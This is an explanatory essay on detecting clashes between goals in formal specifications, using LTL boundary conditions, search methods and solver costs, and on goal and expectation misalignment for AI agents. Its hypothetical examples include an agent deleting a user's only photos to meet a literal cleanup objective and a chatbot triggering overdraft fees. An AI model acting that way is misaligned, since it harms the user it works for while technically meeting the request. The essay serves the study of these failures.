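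The same construction works for two unrelated goals, such as answering every email and respecting legal holds. Taken literally, the definition makes almost any pair of goals divergent. One remedy is to accept only boundary conditions about things the component doesn't control. This allows "Eventually (W and M)", which concerns only the water and the methane, but excludes the odd formula, which depends on what the controller does with the pump.

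Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?*, found that one accepted boundary condition for the mine pump covers five situations, only one of which is a real clash. In the other four, the controller has merely failed to run the pump after high water. In the real clash, the pump is already running, as the high-water goal requires, when high water and methane occur together.

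Luo and colleagues also define non-triviality by logical equivalence, so a boundary condition can't just be a reworded negation of the goals. This is stricter than comparing text, but it can exclude a useful answer. In another example from Robinson and colleagues, a meeting's organiser must learn every invited participant's scheduling constraints within a few days, but for privacy must never learn them. The natural boundary condition is that the organiser eventually invites somebody. This condition is equivalent to the negation of the goals, because any invitation breaks one goal or the other and neither can fail without an invitation. The strict test therefore rejects it, although it is exactly what the designer needs to know. The test would still accept a narrower formula, such as "the organiser invites somebody at the first step", so the divergence would still be noticed.

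### The team drive

The two formulas for the team drive have the same form as the mine-pump goals:

- always, if F then next D
- always, if H then next not D

A full drive (F) corresponds to high water, a drive where only held files remain (H) to methane, and a deletion (D) to running the pump. The boundary condition is therefore

eventually (F and H)

The following stretch of work starts well and then reaches it.

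| Step | F: drive full | H: only held files remain | D: agent deletes a file | Required at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | nothing |
| 1 | yes | no | no | a deletion |
| 2 | no | no | yes | nothing |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | a deletion, and no deletion |

Whatever the agent does at step 4, it breaks one of the user's goals, so the condition meets the logical inconsistency requirement. The condition is minimal because the agent can meet either goal if the user drops the other, by deleting a file at step 4 to meet the storage goal or leaving the files alone to meet the legal-hold goal. It is also not trivial, because an agent that ignores a full drive while there is plenty of junk to delete breaks the storage goal without F and H ever being true together.

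The drive is worse than the mine in one respect, because the agent's proper work brings the clash closer. Running the pump lowers the water, which makes the boundary condition less likely. Each proper cleanup of the drive removes only files that are not on hold, so the share of held files rises. A new court case could also cause the clash within a day by putting everything on the drive under hold.

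The severity of the clash depends on what the user meant, because the formula treats freeing space as deleting files. If the legal hold permits moving files and the agent has an archive tool, a better formula would let it archive held files when nothing else is left to delete, and "eventually (F and H)" would no longer be a boundary condition. Without an archive, the clash is real. Robinson and colleagues point out that inconsistent requirements often reflect inconsistent needs among the people involved, and that developers ought to see these inconsistencies. Here the team needs space and the legal department needs the files, and a user who puts both rules in one request may not have noticed that they can conflict.

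### Why a consistency check finds nothing

*Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* describes the usual way to check goals for conflict. A program joins the goals' formulas into one and tests whether it is satisfiable, meaning at least one possible behaviour makes it true. If none does, the goals conflict.

Goals pass this test if a single behaviour satisfies them all, even one in which the situations they cover never arise. The mine pump goals pass because the mine could stay dry and free of methane, with the pump off forever. Both storage rules for the team drive have the form "if … then …", so they hold if the drive never fills up and their triggers never occur. The two privacy goals for the meeting scheduler also pass, because they hold if nobody ever organises a meeting.

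An engineer might try to prevent this by requiring every trigger to occur at least once. That reveals the scheduler's conflict, because a single invitation is enough for a contradiction, but it doesn't reveal the team drive's. The drive can be full on Monday, when there is junk to delete, and contain only held files on Friday, when there is room to spare. Both "eventually F" and "eventually H" are then true, and no goal fails. The contradiction appears only when the engineer adds "eventually (F and H)". A solver can confirm it immediately, but a person or a program has to propose the combination first.

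Programs that build a model of a system from its goals can also miss this kind of conflict. Degiovanni and colleagues observe that these programs can succeed by building a model where the boundary condition never occurs.

### Realizability

A consistency check lets the program choose everything, including conditions in the mine, whereas a real controller chooses only what the pump does. Realizability therefore divides the variables into those the environment sets and those the component sets. A strategy is a rule that determines the component's next move from what has happened so far. A specification is realizable if some strategy meets all the goals whatever the environment does within the domain properties.

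The mine-pump goals are satisfiable but not realizable. The environment can start with high water and methane at step 0, and every strategy then breaks a goal at step 1. The domain property doesn't prevent this, because it gives the controller some influence over the water only after the pump has run for two steps.

Robinson and colleagues define a closely related situation, in which each of two requirements can be implemented alone but no implementation meets both. In the mine, a program that always leaves the pump off meets the methane goal, and one that always leaves it on meets the high-water goal, but no program meets both goals in every circumstance that can arise.

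The team-drive goals are unrealizable for the same reason if colleagues can fill the drive and the legal department can place any file on hold. A realizability check requires dividing the variables into those the agent controls and those the environment controls. This is fairly easy for an LLM agent, which controls its tool calls, while the environment controls uploads and holds. The check could therefore reject the user's request before the first cleanup.

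A verdict of "unrealizable" would not show the user what to change, however, because the fault may lie in a single goal or in the combination. For instance, an agent cannot guarantee that the drive is never full if colleagues may upload whatever they like, even if that is its only goal. Some checkers also return a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to defeat every possible component. For the drive, that might be one particular sequence of uploads and holds. The boundary condition "eventually (F and H)" covers all such sequences in one short formula, and because it is minimal, it also shows that the two goals fail together, not individually. The user can then decide in advance what the agent should do when the drive is full of files it must keep.

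Two goals can have a boundary condition even when the environment cannot force them to clash. Suppose the meeting program sends the invitations itself. Its two privacy goals are then realizable, because it can meet both by never inviting anybody. A realizability check would approve the specification, even though a program could satisfy it without ever arranging a meeting. The boundary condition, that the program invites somebody, exposes the problem because the program's purpose is to invite people. An agent with enough control over its surroundings could likewise meet a pair of divergent goals by avoiding the work that makes them clash.

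## How does a program find the circumstances in which goals clash?

A solver, software that decides whether an LTL formula is satisfiable, can check a proposed boundary condition. For the two team-drive goals, the check takes five solver calls: one to see whether the proposal contradicts the goals, two to see whether dropping either goal removes the contradiction, and two to compare the proposal with the negated goals, once in each direction. Finding a boundary condition to propose is harder because there are infinitely many formulas to choose from. Most of the research since 1998 has addressed this step.

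### Fixed patterns

The 1998 paper that named divergence gave analysts three ready-made patterns, as an alternative to deriving each condition by regression. Degiovanni and colleagues reprint them in their 2016 paper. The pattern called Achieve-Avoid has two goals and a domain property:

- always, if P then eventually Q (goal)
- always, if R then from that moment on never S (goal)
- always, if Q then S (domain property)

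The pattern's boundary condition is "eventually (P and R)". Suppose a court can freeze the team drive, after which nobody may change anything on it. Let P be a full drive, Q a deletion, R the freeze and S any change to the drive. The analyst substitutes these for the letters and finds that the goals clash if the drive is full at the moment of the freeze. This needs no search, and the result is short and easy to understand.

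It also misses conflicts in which P and R are never true at the same time. If the court freezes the drive on Monday and the drive fills up on Friday, the goals clash just as badly. The condition "eventually (R and, then or later, P)" covers this case as well as the one where P and R are true together.

The other two patterns concern situations that end too early. In one, the goals are "always, if P then eventually Q" and "always, if Q then P". For example, an agent might have to send a reminder for every overdue invoice, but only while the invoice is overdue. The goals clash if the customer pays before the reminder goes out. Few users would mind, so a correct boundary condition can still be a false alarm.

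A pattern applies only to goals that match its form exactly. The original team-drive goals don't fit Achieve-Avoid, because the legal-hold rule forbids a deletion only at the next step, not forever.

### Exits from a graph

The 2016 method of Degiovanni and colleagues handles a much wider range of goals. It starts from a tableau, a finite graph that represents every behaviour satisfying the goals and domain properties. To build it, the program splits each formula into what must be true now and what must be true from the next step on. "Always P" becomes "P now, and always P from the next step". "Eventually P" creates a branch, since either P is true now or "eventually P" carries over to the next step. "If F then next D" also creates a branch, because either the drive is not full now or a deletion comes next.

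For the two team-drive goals, this produces four kinds of first step:

- The drive is not full, and it contains files that are not on hold.
- It contains files that are not on hold, and a deletion comes next.
- The drive is not full, and no deletion comes next.
- A deletion comes next, and no deletion comes next.

The program removes the last kind of step because nothing can follow it. It also removes any node whose successors have all been removed, and any node with an "eventually" that no path fulfils. In each of the three remaining kinds of step, at least one of F and H is false. The graph therefore contains no step at which both are true, and the program reports this way of leaving the graph as "eventually (F and H)".

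The program also follows longer paths to later exits and puts "eventually" in front of each one. The resulting formula can be too broad to contradict the goals, so a solver filters out every candidate that fails the definition. For goals that require an event to happen eventually, the program instead looks for paths that stay inside the graph forever without reaching the event. It accepts such goals only in the forms "eventually Q" and "always, if P then eventually Q".

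The method can miss conditions even for tiny specifications. Degiovanni and colleagues give the example of the goals "always next p" and "eventually not p". Both hold only if p is false at the first step and true at every later step, so the boundary condition is that p is true at the first step. The program can't produce this condition because all its candidates contain a temporal operator. The three candidates it produces for this example all fail the filter.

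On nine specifications with at most five formulas each, the whole procedure took between 0.20 and 11.68 seconds, nearly all of it spent building the graph. For each of the three 1998 patterns, it found a condition more general than the pattern's own. However, the conditions it finds are hard to read, such as the one for the London Ambulance Service, which contains 58 logical connectives.

### Evolving a formula

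*A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification* (Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues, 2018) uses trial and error instead of the graph. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, makes new ones by combining and altering them, and keeps those with the best scores. Here the candidates are formulas, and the initial population consists of every part of the goals and domain properties, plus the negation of each part. Crossover joins two formulas with an operator such as "and", or replaces part of one with part of the other. Mutation changes, removes or negates part of a formula.

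In the team drive example, crossover might join F and H into "F and H". Another crossover could replace "if H then next not D" in the legal-hold goal with this, which gives "always (F and H)". Mutating "always" to "eventually" then produces the condition we want, "eventually (F and H)".

The score rewards each part of the definition separately. A candidate gets 1 point if it contradicts the goals, up to 1 point for minimality (shared equally among the goals), half a point if it differs from the negated goals, and a bonus of 1 divided by its length. For the team drive the scores come out like this:

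| Candidate | Contradicts the goals | Minimality | Not the negated goals | Length bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 |
| eventually (F and next not D) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| eventually (F and H) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| F and H | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.83 |

Every boundary condition scores more than 2.5. But the formula that covers only the first step scores higher than the one that covers all steps, because it is one operator shorter. The score helps the search find a boundary condition, but it is little help in choosing the one an engineer would want.

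The benchmark has 16 specifications, which later papers reused. They range from textbook examples with one or two goals to a 21-goal specification of AMBA, a standard for connecting the parts of a chip. The algorithm ran ten times on each specification, for 50 generations per run, and found a condition in at least three of the ten runs every time. On the mine pump, it succeeded in all ten runs, after 2 seconds on average. On the ambulance service, which has five goals, it succeeded in three runs and needed about 26 minutes. On AMBA, it succeeded in six runs and needed almost two hours.

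The tableau method could not finish the larger specifications within three hours. On the smaller ones, it found some conditions that neither implied nor followed from the genetic algorithm's results. One of the 1998 patterns also produced such conditions. Degiovanni and colleagues therefore recommend applying the patterns wherever they fit, then searching for further conditions.

The search is not exhaustive, so an unsuccessful run does not show that the goals are compatible. It can also be slow. On a lift controller with 12 goals, the five unsuccessful runs took more than six hours on average.

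### Small edits to a good formula

Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm*, found that boundary conditions tend to look alike. For instance, "always (W and M)" and "eventually (W and M)" differ in a single operator. They ran the two earlier methods for 24 hours and compared the results. On the mine pump they collected 913 different conditions, and 98% of them were within three small edits of another. The figure was above 70% for 14 of the 16 specifications.

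Their program, LOGION, makes use of this by changing one formula a little at a time:

1. Start from the negated goals, which meet every part of the definition except non-triviality.
2. Make up to 50 variants, each by renaming, inserting or deleting one symbol somewhere in the formula.
3. Score the variants with the genetic algorithm's formula, and save every boundary condition among them.
4. Move to the variant with the best score, avoiding formulas visited in the last four steps, and repeat until time runs out.

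With an hour per run, LOGION succeeded in all ten runs on 13 of the 16 specifications. It found its first condition for the ambulance service after 1.2 seconds on average, while the genetic algorithm took 15 minutes on the same computer and succeeded in only six runs. Neither program found anything for AMBA. Checking each AMBA candidate requires 24 solver calls on a long formula: one for the contradiction, 21 for minimality and two for non-triviality. One step with 50 variants therefore takes up to 1,200 calls.

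Zhong and colleagues also reran the tableau method, which finished only five of the 16 specifications within three hours. The ambulance service specification was not one of the five, although the 2016 paper reports that the method finished it in 11.68 seconds. The two papers may have used different versions of the specification. Running times from different papers can also be compared only roughly.

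### Building the formula from the goals

*SyntacBC*, one of two methods in *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals*, does almost no searching. It writes down the negated goals, which for the team drive say that the storage goal fails or the legal-hold goal fails. It then replaces one half with a special case, for example that the storage goal fails at the first step:

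(F and next not D) or eventually (H and next D)

A solver only needs to confirm that the special case is compatible with the domain properties and the other goals. The formula meets the rest of the definition because of how the program builds it. SyntacBC took 0.005 seconds on the mine pump and 0.02 seconds on the ambulance service, and it found conditions for 13 of the 15 specifications tried.

The formula is the team-drive version of the odd mine-pump formula, which describes bad control rather than a clash between goals. Almost any set of goals has a formula like this, so SyntacBC's success rate isn't evidence of real clashes. The same problem weakens the earlier results from the genetic algorithm and LOGION, because both count a formula as a success if it meets the same definition.

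On the remaining two specifications, a load balancer and the lift controller, SyntacBC reported that no boundary condition exists. In both, one goal follows from the others, so dropping it changes nothing and no formula can be minimal. An earlier program had reported boundary conditions for both, which the 2022 paper attributes to a bug in that program's solver. The genetic algorithm and LOGION used the same solver, so their successes on these two specifications are also doubtful.

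Redundant goals would be a practical problem with an agent, because people repeat themselves for emphasis. Suppose the user of the team drive adds, "and even if the drive is full, don't delete anything when only held files are left". This instruction already follows from the legal-hold rule. The storage goal now clashes with both, and dropping either one leaves the clash in place, so taken literally, the three goals have no boundary condition. A tool would have to remove redundant goals before looking for a boundary condition.

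*SemanticBC*, the other method in the 2022 paper, comes closer to what people mean by a clash. It looks for two behaviours that differ in only one letter at one step, where one behaviour breaks only the first goal and the other breaks only the second. In the team drive example, F and H are both true at step 0 in each behaviour. A deletion at step 1 breaks the legal-hold rule in one behaviour, and the lack of a deletion at that step breaks the storage goal in the other. The program then removes the letter on which they differ, leaving a set of circumstances in which one goal or the other fails whatever the agent decides about that letter.

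To do this for all behaviours at once, the program translates each goal into an automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the behaviours satisfying the goal's formula, and then combines the automata. The engineer can restrict the differing letter to ones the component controls, such as deletions. The output also includes the two goals and the decision on which they clash, which a user could act on.

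SemanticBC took 0.05 seconds on the mine pump. It produced readable formulas for 11 of the 15 specifications, including the ambulance service. Each formula describes a single behaviour, so it can contain details irrelevant to the clash. For example, one specification requires a lift to open its doors after every call, but only once it has reached the floor. One of SemanticBC's formulas for this lift includes the detail that nobody ever calls it again. The genetic algorithm found a clearer condition, in which somebody keeps calling and the lift never arrives. This condition suggests that the specification is missing a goal that the lift eventually reaches the caller.

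### Too many answers

LOGION found an average of 27,112 boundary conditions for the mine pump in one hour, which is too many for a person to read. The simplest way to reduce the number is the generality measure, under which the program keeps only the more general of two conditions when one implies the other. For example, "F and H at the first step" implies "eventually (F and H)", so the program keeps only the latter.

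Generality cannot compare conditions when neither implies the other. Take this one for the team drive:

(F and H) or eventually (F and next not D)

It doesn't imply "eventually (F and H)", because an agent could ignore a full drive that still contains junk. The reverse implication also fails, because F and H might first be true together at step 5, with a deletion at step 6. Yet both formulas describe the same clash.

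Luo and colleagues proposed the contrasty measure for such cases. Condition A is a *witness* of condition B if "B and not A" is no longer a boundary condition, which suggests that A already contains whatever made B a clash. If we exclude "eventually (F and H)" from the formula above, only the agent's neglect of a full drive remains. That neglect breaks the storage goal on its own, so the result fails minimality and is not a boundary condition. When each formula is a witness of the other, as here, the program keeps the shorter one. If only one is a witness, the program keeps that one.

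For the mine pump, the genetic algorithm produced about 41 conditions per run. Filtering by generality left 4.5 on average, and filtering by contrasty left 1.4. Contrasty left fewer than three for all ten specifications where the algorithm found any conditions. Luo and colleagues also built contrasty into the search. Each time their program finds a condition, it adds the condition's negation to the domain properties so that the search can't return to the same clash. This cut the time for the mine pump from 146 to 61 seconds.

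The 2022 paper shows a serious flaw in the contrasty measure. SyntacBC's odd formula is a witness of "eventually (F and H)", but not the other way round. Given both, the program would keep the formula that describes bad control and discard the one that describes the clash. With the generality measure, it would keep both, because neither formula implies the other.

The remedy from the mine pump, accepting only conditions about things the component doesn't control, would solve most of this. On the team drive, it leaves only formulas about F and H. If F and H are never true together, an agent can always meet both goals by deleting a file after each step at which the drive is full and leaving the files alone otherwise. Every boundary condition about F and H alone therefore implies "eventually (F and H)", so the generality measure is enough to find that condition.

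### Ranking by likelihood

When several different clashes remain, an engineer wants to know which to deal with first. In *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting* (2018), Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how likely each clash is without data on how often events occur. Their program counts all the behaviours of a given length that the domain properties allow, and then counts those that reach the boundary condition for the first time at the last step. The estimated likelihood is the second number divided by the first.

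On the team drive, F and H can each be true or false, which gives four possibilities at each step. One of the four is the clash. (D doubles every count and cancels out.)

| Length | All behaviours | First clash at the last step | Share | Share with a clash by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | 64 | 9 | 14% | 58% |

The measure uses the fourth column, which falls towards zero as the behaviours get longer. It falls because the clash has already happened in most behaviours, as the last column shows, not because the clash is becoming less likely.

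In the paper's main example, the mine pump, the share for "eventually (W and M)" falls from 22% to almost zero. The share for the condition that covers five situations, only one of them a real clash, stays at about 6.2% up to length 1,000. Degiovanni and colleagues conclude that engineers should deal with this second condition first.

But the share of behaviours that reach the condition for the first time can't stay constant like that, because each behaviour can do so only once. The 6.2% looks like the share of behaviours in which the condition occurs at the last step, whether or not it occurred earlier. By that count, high water with methane would occur in about one behaviour in five and rank first. Luo and colleagues also rank it first, but their reason is that four of the five situations in the other condition should not count.

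Even a correct count treats all behaviours as equally likely, but on a real team drive, H becomes more likely with every cleanup. A rough estimate from the drive's administrator would probably be better than the count. Counting takes about a second for behaviours of up to 1,000 steps.

### The cost of a check on every request

Almost all of these methods depend on LTL satisfiability, which is PSPACE-complete. This means that a program can decide it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, and that every other problem with this property can be translated into it. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Short formulas are usually far from the worst case, as the published times show:

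| Method | Mine pump (2 goals) | Ambulance service (5 goals) | AMBA (21 goals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tableau | 11 s | 12 s | not finished in 3 hours |
| Genetic algorithm | 2 s | 26 min, in 3 of 10 runs | 2 hours, in 6 of 10 runs |
| LOGION | 0.3 s | 1.2 s | nothing in 1 hour |
| SyntacBC | 0.005 s | 0.02 s | not tested |
| SemanticBC | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | not tested |

The times for the genetic algorithm and LOGION are averages for finding the first condition, while the other times cover the whole run. The times were measured on different computers.

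SemanticBC could check a request with two to five goals before the agent's first tool call without the user noticing the delay. But the running time depends on more than the number of goals. SemanticBC needed 37 seconds for a specification with one goal and six domain properties, and almost five minutes for the lift controller. A company's standing instructions to an agent could easily contain more rules than either specification, which would make a complete check on every request too slow.

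The standing rules and domain properties rarely change, so a program could do much of the work before the request arrives by comparing them with each other overnight. If there are 20 standing rules and the user adds one goal, only 20 of the 210 possible pairs are left to compare.

The program still has to take the remaining rules into account when it checks a pair. Suppose the agent must delete or archive something whenever the drive is full, must not delete when only held files remain, and must not archive when the files are confidential. Any two of these rules can be met in all circumstances, but the three together clash on a full drive of held, confidential files. SemanticBC treats the other rules as domain properties while it examines a pair, which finds the clash but makes the formula for every pair longer.

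### Language models and solvers

*LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses small open-weight language models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to translate requirements into LTL. It restricts the models' output so that the formulas are well formed, then checks the formulas for consistency. A consistency check alone would pass the two team-drive goals.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) covers planning when the situation is already known. The user states goals in ordinary language, and the system finds the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both need the evening, so the system reports that they conflict and offers to drop either one. For a one-off task, this may be more useful than a boundary condition because it concerns today's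 facts. It would not warn about a conflict that arises only later, such as when a drive that is half empty today is full of held files in March.

Language models can also find conflicts without a solver. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested them on instructions that contained known conflicts. Proprietary models in particular were good at detecting the conflicts when asked to. But most models usually didn't mention any conflict to the user when asked to carry out the instructions. Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when the instructions contained more of them.

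None of these three systems has a language model propose boundary conditions for a solver to verify, though this approach looks promising. Proposing conditions takes the most computation in the older methods, and a model given "free space when the drive is full" and "never delete held files" may well propose a full drive containing only held files. Five short solver calls would then confirm the clash. The solver would reject false proposals, and a rule that proposals may mention only what the agent doesn't control would exclude the odd formulas. The solver could not detect a clash that the model failed to propose, so passing this check would tell the user about as much as a genetic algorithm search that found nothing.

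## Is a clash of goals the right thing to look for between an agent and its user?

The methods described so far compare a user's goals with each other. If somebody had written down the agent's objective, a program could add it to those goals and look for circumstances in which it conflicts with them. That would catch some problems but miss a common kind, in which the agent could easily have satisfied both its own objective and the user's goals but did not.

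Suppose the team drive holds the only copies of some photos. The user wants to keep them but never said so, because it seemed obvious. The agent's objective is to delete a file whenever the drive is full. When the drive fills up, the agent deletes the photos because they are the largest old files. This meets the agent's objective but not the user's, although deleting a few old installers from the drive would have met both.

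### Three tests on the same pair of goals

Assume for now that the agent's objective is available as a formula. Two more letters describe the photos:

- R: only these photos remain on the drive.
- X: the agent deletes one of these photos.

The objective is still "always, if F then next D", and the user's unspoken goal is "always, not X". Two domain properties connect them: deleting a photo is a deletion, and when only these photos remain, any deletion removes one of them. A program could then run three tests.

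A *compatibility* test checks whether any behaviour satisfies both the objective and the user's goal. It finds one immediately, because the agent can delete junk.

A *divergence* test looks for a boundary condition. Here it finds "eventually (F and R)", meaning that the drive eventually becomes full and contains only the photos. That clash is real, but the drive might take years to reach that state, and the agent deleted the photos long before then.

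A *guarantee* test checks whether the objective is enough to ensure the user's goal:

objective, domain properties ⊨ user's goal

This has the same form as the check that KAOS applies to a refinement, where the subgoals must be sufficient for their parent goal. It fails here because deleting the photos satisfies everything on the left but violates the goal on the right.

The tests come apart when the objective or the drive changes:

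| Agent's objective | Can both goals hold? | When do they clash? | Are the photos guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything on the drive tonight | No | Always | No |
| Delete a file whenever the drive is full | Yes | When the drive is full and only the photos remain | No |
| The same, on a drive that always contains some junk | Yes | Never | No |
| Delete only files that have a copy elsewhere | Yes | Never | Yes |

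A search for clashes would find nothing in the third row, yet the photos would be in as much danger as before. Only the guarantee test distinguishes that row from the last one.

An objective that passes the guarantee test also passes the other two, provided the agent can achieve it. If the objective entails the user's goal, dropping that goal never removes a contradiction, so no boundary condition can be minimal. Each of the user's goals still needs its own test. An agent that deletes only files with a copy elsewhere keeps the photos safe but will leave the drive full once it runs out of such files.

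### Why the lost photos are an obstacle

The obvious description of the loss is "eventually X". It contradicts the user's goal without any help from the agent's objective, so dropping the objective leaves the contradiction in place, and the minimality condition excludes the formula. Adding detail doesn't help. A formula that includes the deletion of a photo still contradicts the user's goal on its own, while one that mentions only a full drive with junk on it leaves the agent free to meet both goals. (The formula "(F and next not D) or eventually X" does pass, but it is one of the odd formulas that exist for almost any pair of goals.)

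Minimality makes sense when both goals belong to the user, who needs to know that they can't have both and may want to give up a little of each. But the user has no reason to compromise with the agent's objective, for example by letting it delete some of the photos they want to keep. To the user, that objective is a fact about the environment, like the working habits of an ambulance crew, so it belongs among the domain properties.

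With the objective moved there, only one goal is left. Van Lamsweerde and Letier point out that an obstacle is a boundary condition for a single goal. Logical inconsistency becomes the obstruction condition, and minimality becomes domain-consistency, because removing the only goal leaves the formula and the domain properties, which must not contradict each other. "Eventually X" meets both conditions, so the loss of the photos is an obstacle to the user's goal.

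Regression can turn this into a usable warning. Suppose the agent's rule is to delete the largest old file whenever the drive is full, and let L mean that the largest old file is one of the photos. Then "eventually (F and L)" guarantees the loss. This condition concerns only what is on the drive, and the user can check L today by sorting the files by size. But deriving it requires the agent's rule for choosing files, which the objective doesn't contain. Without that rule, the obstacle is just that the agent deletes the photos, which is correct but doesn't indicate when that would happen.

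### Goal misalignment

Researchers in AI planning reached the guarantee test in a different way. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies a minimal version of the problem of giving an AI system the right objective, with no rewards and no chance events. A state is a set of facts that are true. Each action has preconditions, a set of facts it makes true, and a set of facts it makes false. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

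Let G be the goal the user states and G* the goal the user really has. Let result(π) be the facts that are true after a plan π, worked out from what the agent can actually do and where it actually starts. The stated goal is misaligned if there is a plan π for which

result(π) ⊇ G, but result(π) ⊉ G*

In words, some plan achieves everything the user asked for but not everything the user wanted.

In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones left at the bottom of a cupboard. The user wanted good tea but forgot to say so, or didn't know the poor leaves were there. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) applies the same definition to language models. In its example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at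 once from the current account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees.

In each example, the agent could have achieved both the stated goal and the real goal. The definition expresses the guarantee test in planning terms, and a goal is misaligned if it fails that test.

In the planning version, a goal describes only the final state, whereas an LTL goal can also describe the states leading up to it. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that extra facts can record earlier events, such as "the robot has used the ladder", and that the goal can include a side effect to avoid as a negated fact. A more serious restriction is the assumption that G is part of G*, which means that users may say too little but never ask for something they don't want. This excludes a user who says "delete" but would have preferred "archive".

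### Recovering the real goal from a plan

The robot cannot guess G* from the word "tea". Asking "is that all?" won't help much either, because the user takes the missing parts for granted. Mechergui and Sreedharan remark that nobody would think to specify that tea needs water, so they use a plan from the user as another source of information.

The user tells the robot to fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, which the user doesn't know. But it can simulate the plan in a model of what the user *believes* it can do, and see what the user expects to be true at the end: there is tea, it comes from good leaves, the ladder stands by the cupboard, and the robot has used it. The method assumes that G* lies somewhere within this expected final state. From there it proceeds as follows:

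1. If the robot can't achieve even the stated goal, report that no plan exists.
2. If it can achieve the whole expected final state by some other route, do that and ask nothing.
3. Otherwise, ask about one expected fact at a time, starting with the most informative: would you mind if I didn't use the ladder?
4. If the user wants the fact, add it to the goal. If the enlarged goal is out of reach, report that no plan exists.
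5. If the user doesn't care about it, drop it. If everything that remains is now achievable, stop asking and do it.

To choose the questions, the algorithm estimates how likely each fact is to be part of the real goal. The estimate depends on how well the fact explains the length of the user's plan:

P(fact is in G*) ∝ e^(−β · |cost of the user's plan − cost of the cheapest plan for G plus the fact|)

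Both costs count actions in the user's model, and β represents how carefully people plan. The user's tea plan has five actions. If good leaves require all five, the difference is zero and the weight is 1. If tea made with water takes only two actions, the difference is three and, with β = 1, the weight is about 0.05. The formula treats the water as an unlikely part of the goal because wanting water doesn't explain why the plan includes the ladder. This is a sensible way to choose questions but a poor guide to what the user cares about, because people want many things that add no actions to their plan.

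The photos are one of those things. If the user plans to delete last year's video exports from the drive, the expected final state includes free space and the photos still in place. If the exports turn out to be locked, the agent looks for another way to free space that leaves everything else as the user expected. There is no such way, because some other file would have to be deleted, so the agent has to ask the user, perhaps about deleting the old installers. It won't delete the photos without asking, even though nobody mentioned them.

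Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems from five domains. They deleted one random fact from each goal to make the request incomplete, and they removed preconditions and negative effects from the user's model, which made the simulated user too optimistic about what the robot could do. In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot found a plan for the whole expected final state and asked no questions. But in the block-stacking domain it asked about nearly every fact it could, and one planetary rover problem took 29 questions on average, probably more than a user would tolerate for a single request.

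They also proved that deciding whether the robot can reach the real goal with at most K questions is PSPACE-hard, because any ordinary planning problem can be converted into one of these. The proof gives the user a model with a made-up action that achieves the goal at once. The user's plan then contains no useful hints, so the robot still has to solve the original planning problem.

A larger obstacle to using this with an LLM agent is that the algorithm needs the user's model and plan as inputs. A user who types "free up some space" supplies neither. Even with both, inferring the goal is difficult for a language model. Sikes and Sreedharan gave several open-weight models the robot's model, the user's model and the user's plan, and told them to name the user's real goals. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, named exactly the right hidden goals in 15% to 56% of cases, depending on the domain, and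 none of the models asked the user anything unprompted. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, which might well do better.

### When the user is wrong about the world

In the cases so far, the user has said too little. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) covers the case of a user who specifies the objective carefully and still gets the wrong result. The setting also differs, because the agent maximises a reward and its actions can have uncertain effects.

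In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user is mistaken about which is which. Any reward that looks right to the user therefore makes the agent press the unsafe switch. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for the agent to discover, because none works both in the world as the user believes it to be and in the real one.

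The example depends on rewards being attached to actions. In this formalism, the agent earns rewards only for actions, and it can't act after reaching an end state, so the user can reward only the two presses. If the user could reward *arriving* at the safe end, one reward would work in both worlds. The theorem is only that such cases exist, so it still holds. But the practical lesson seems to be narrower than "there is no true reward". It is that an objective describing outcomes is more reliable than one prescribing actions when the user is wrong about the world. For example, an agent told to "empty the folder called Old" would delete the photos if a colleague had moved them there without the user knowing.

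Comparing objectives can therefore miss the problem, because the user and the agent may have the same objective word for word and still disagree about what it leads to.

The paper therefore replaces the true reward with a set of expectations about how often the agent should visit certain states. The simplest are "never" and "at some point". A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and a reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for the agent in the real world breaks an expectation. This definition is more lenient than that of goal misalignment because it counts only behaviour that the agent might choose, whereas goal misalignment counts any plan that achieves the stated goal as a counterexample, however roundabout.

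The algorithm starts from the user's picture of the world and works out every policy that would be optimal if that picture were accurate. A state that none of these policies visits might be forbidden, and a state that all of them visit might be a goal. The agent then looks for a policy that, in the real world, avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possible goal. If there isn't one, it asks the user about individual states. In the drive example, if none of the cleanups the user would consider optimal deletes the photos, the agent treats any state where the photos are gone as one to avoid until the user says otherwise.

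On small grid worlds, with up to 144 squares, the algorithm used between 1.4 and 14.3 queries on average and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that infers the intended reward from the stated one, broke about one to six expectations per problem. This comparison favours the new method because the older one was not allowed to make queries. The new method's guarantee requires a correct model of the user's beliefs, which it was given in the experiments.

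### Nearly every request fails the guarantee test

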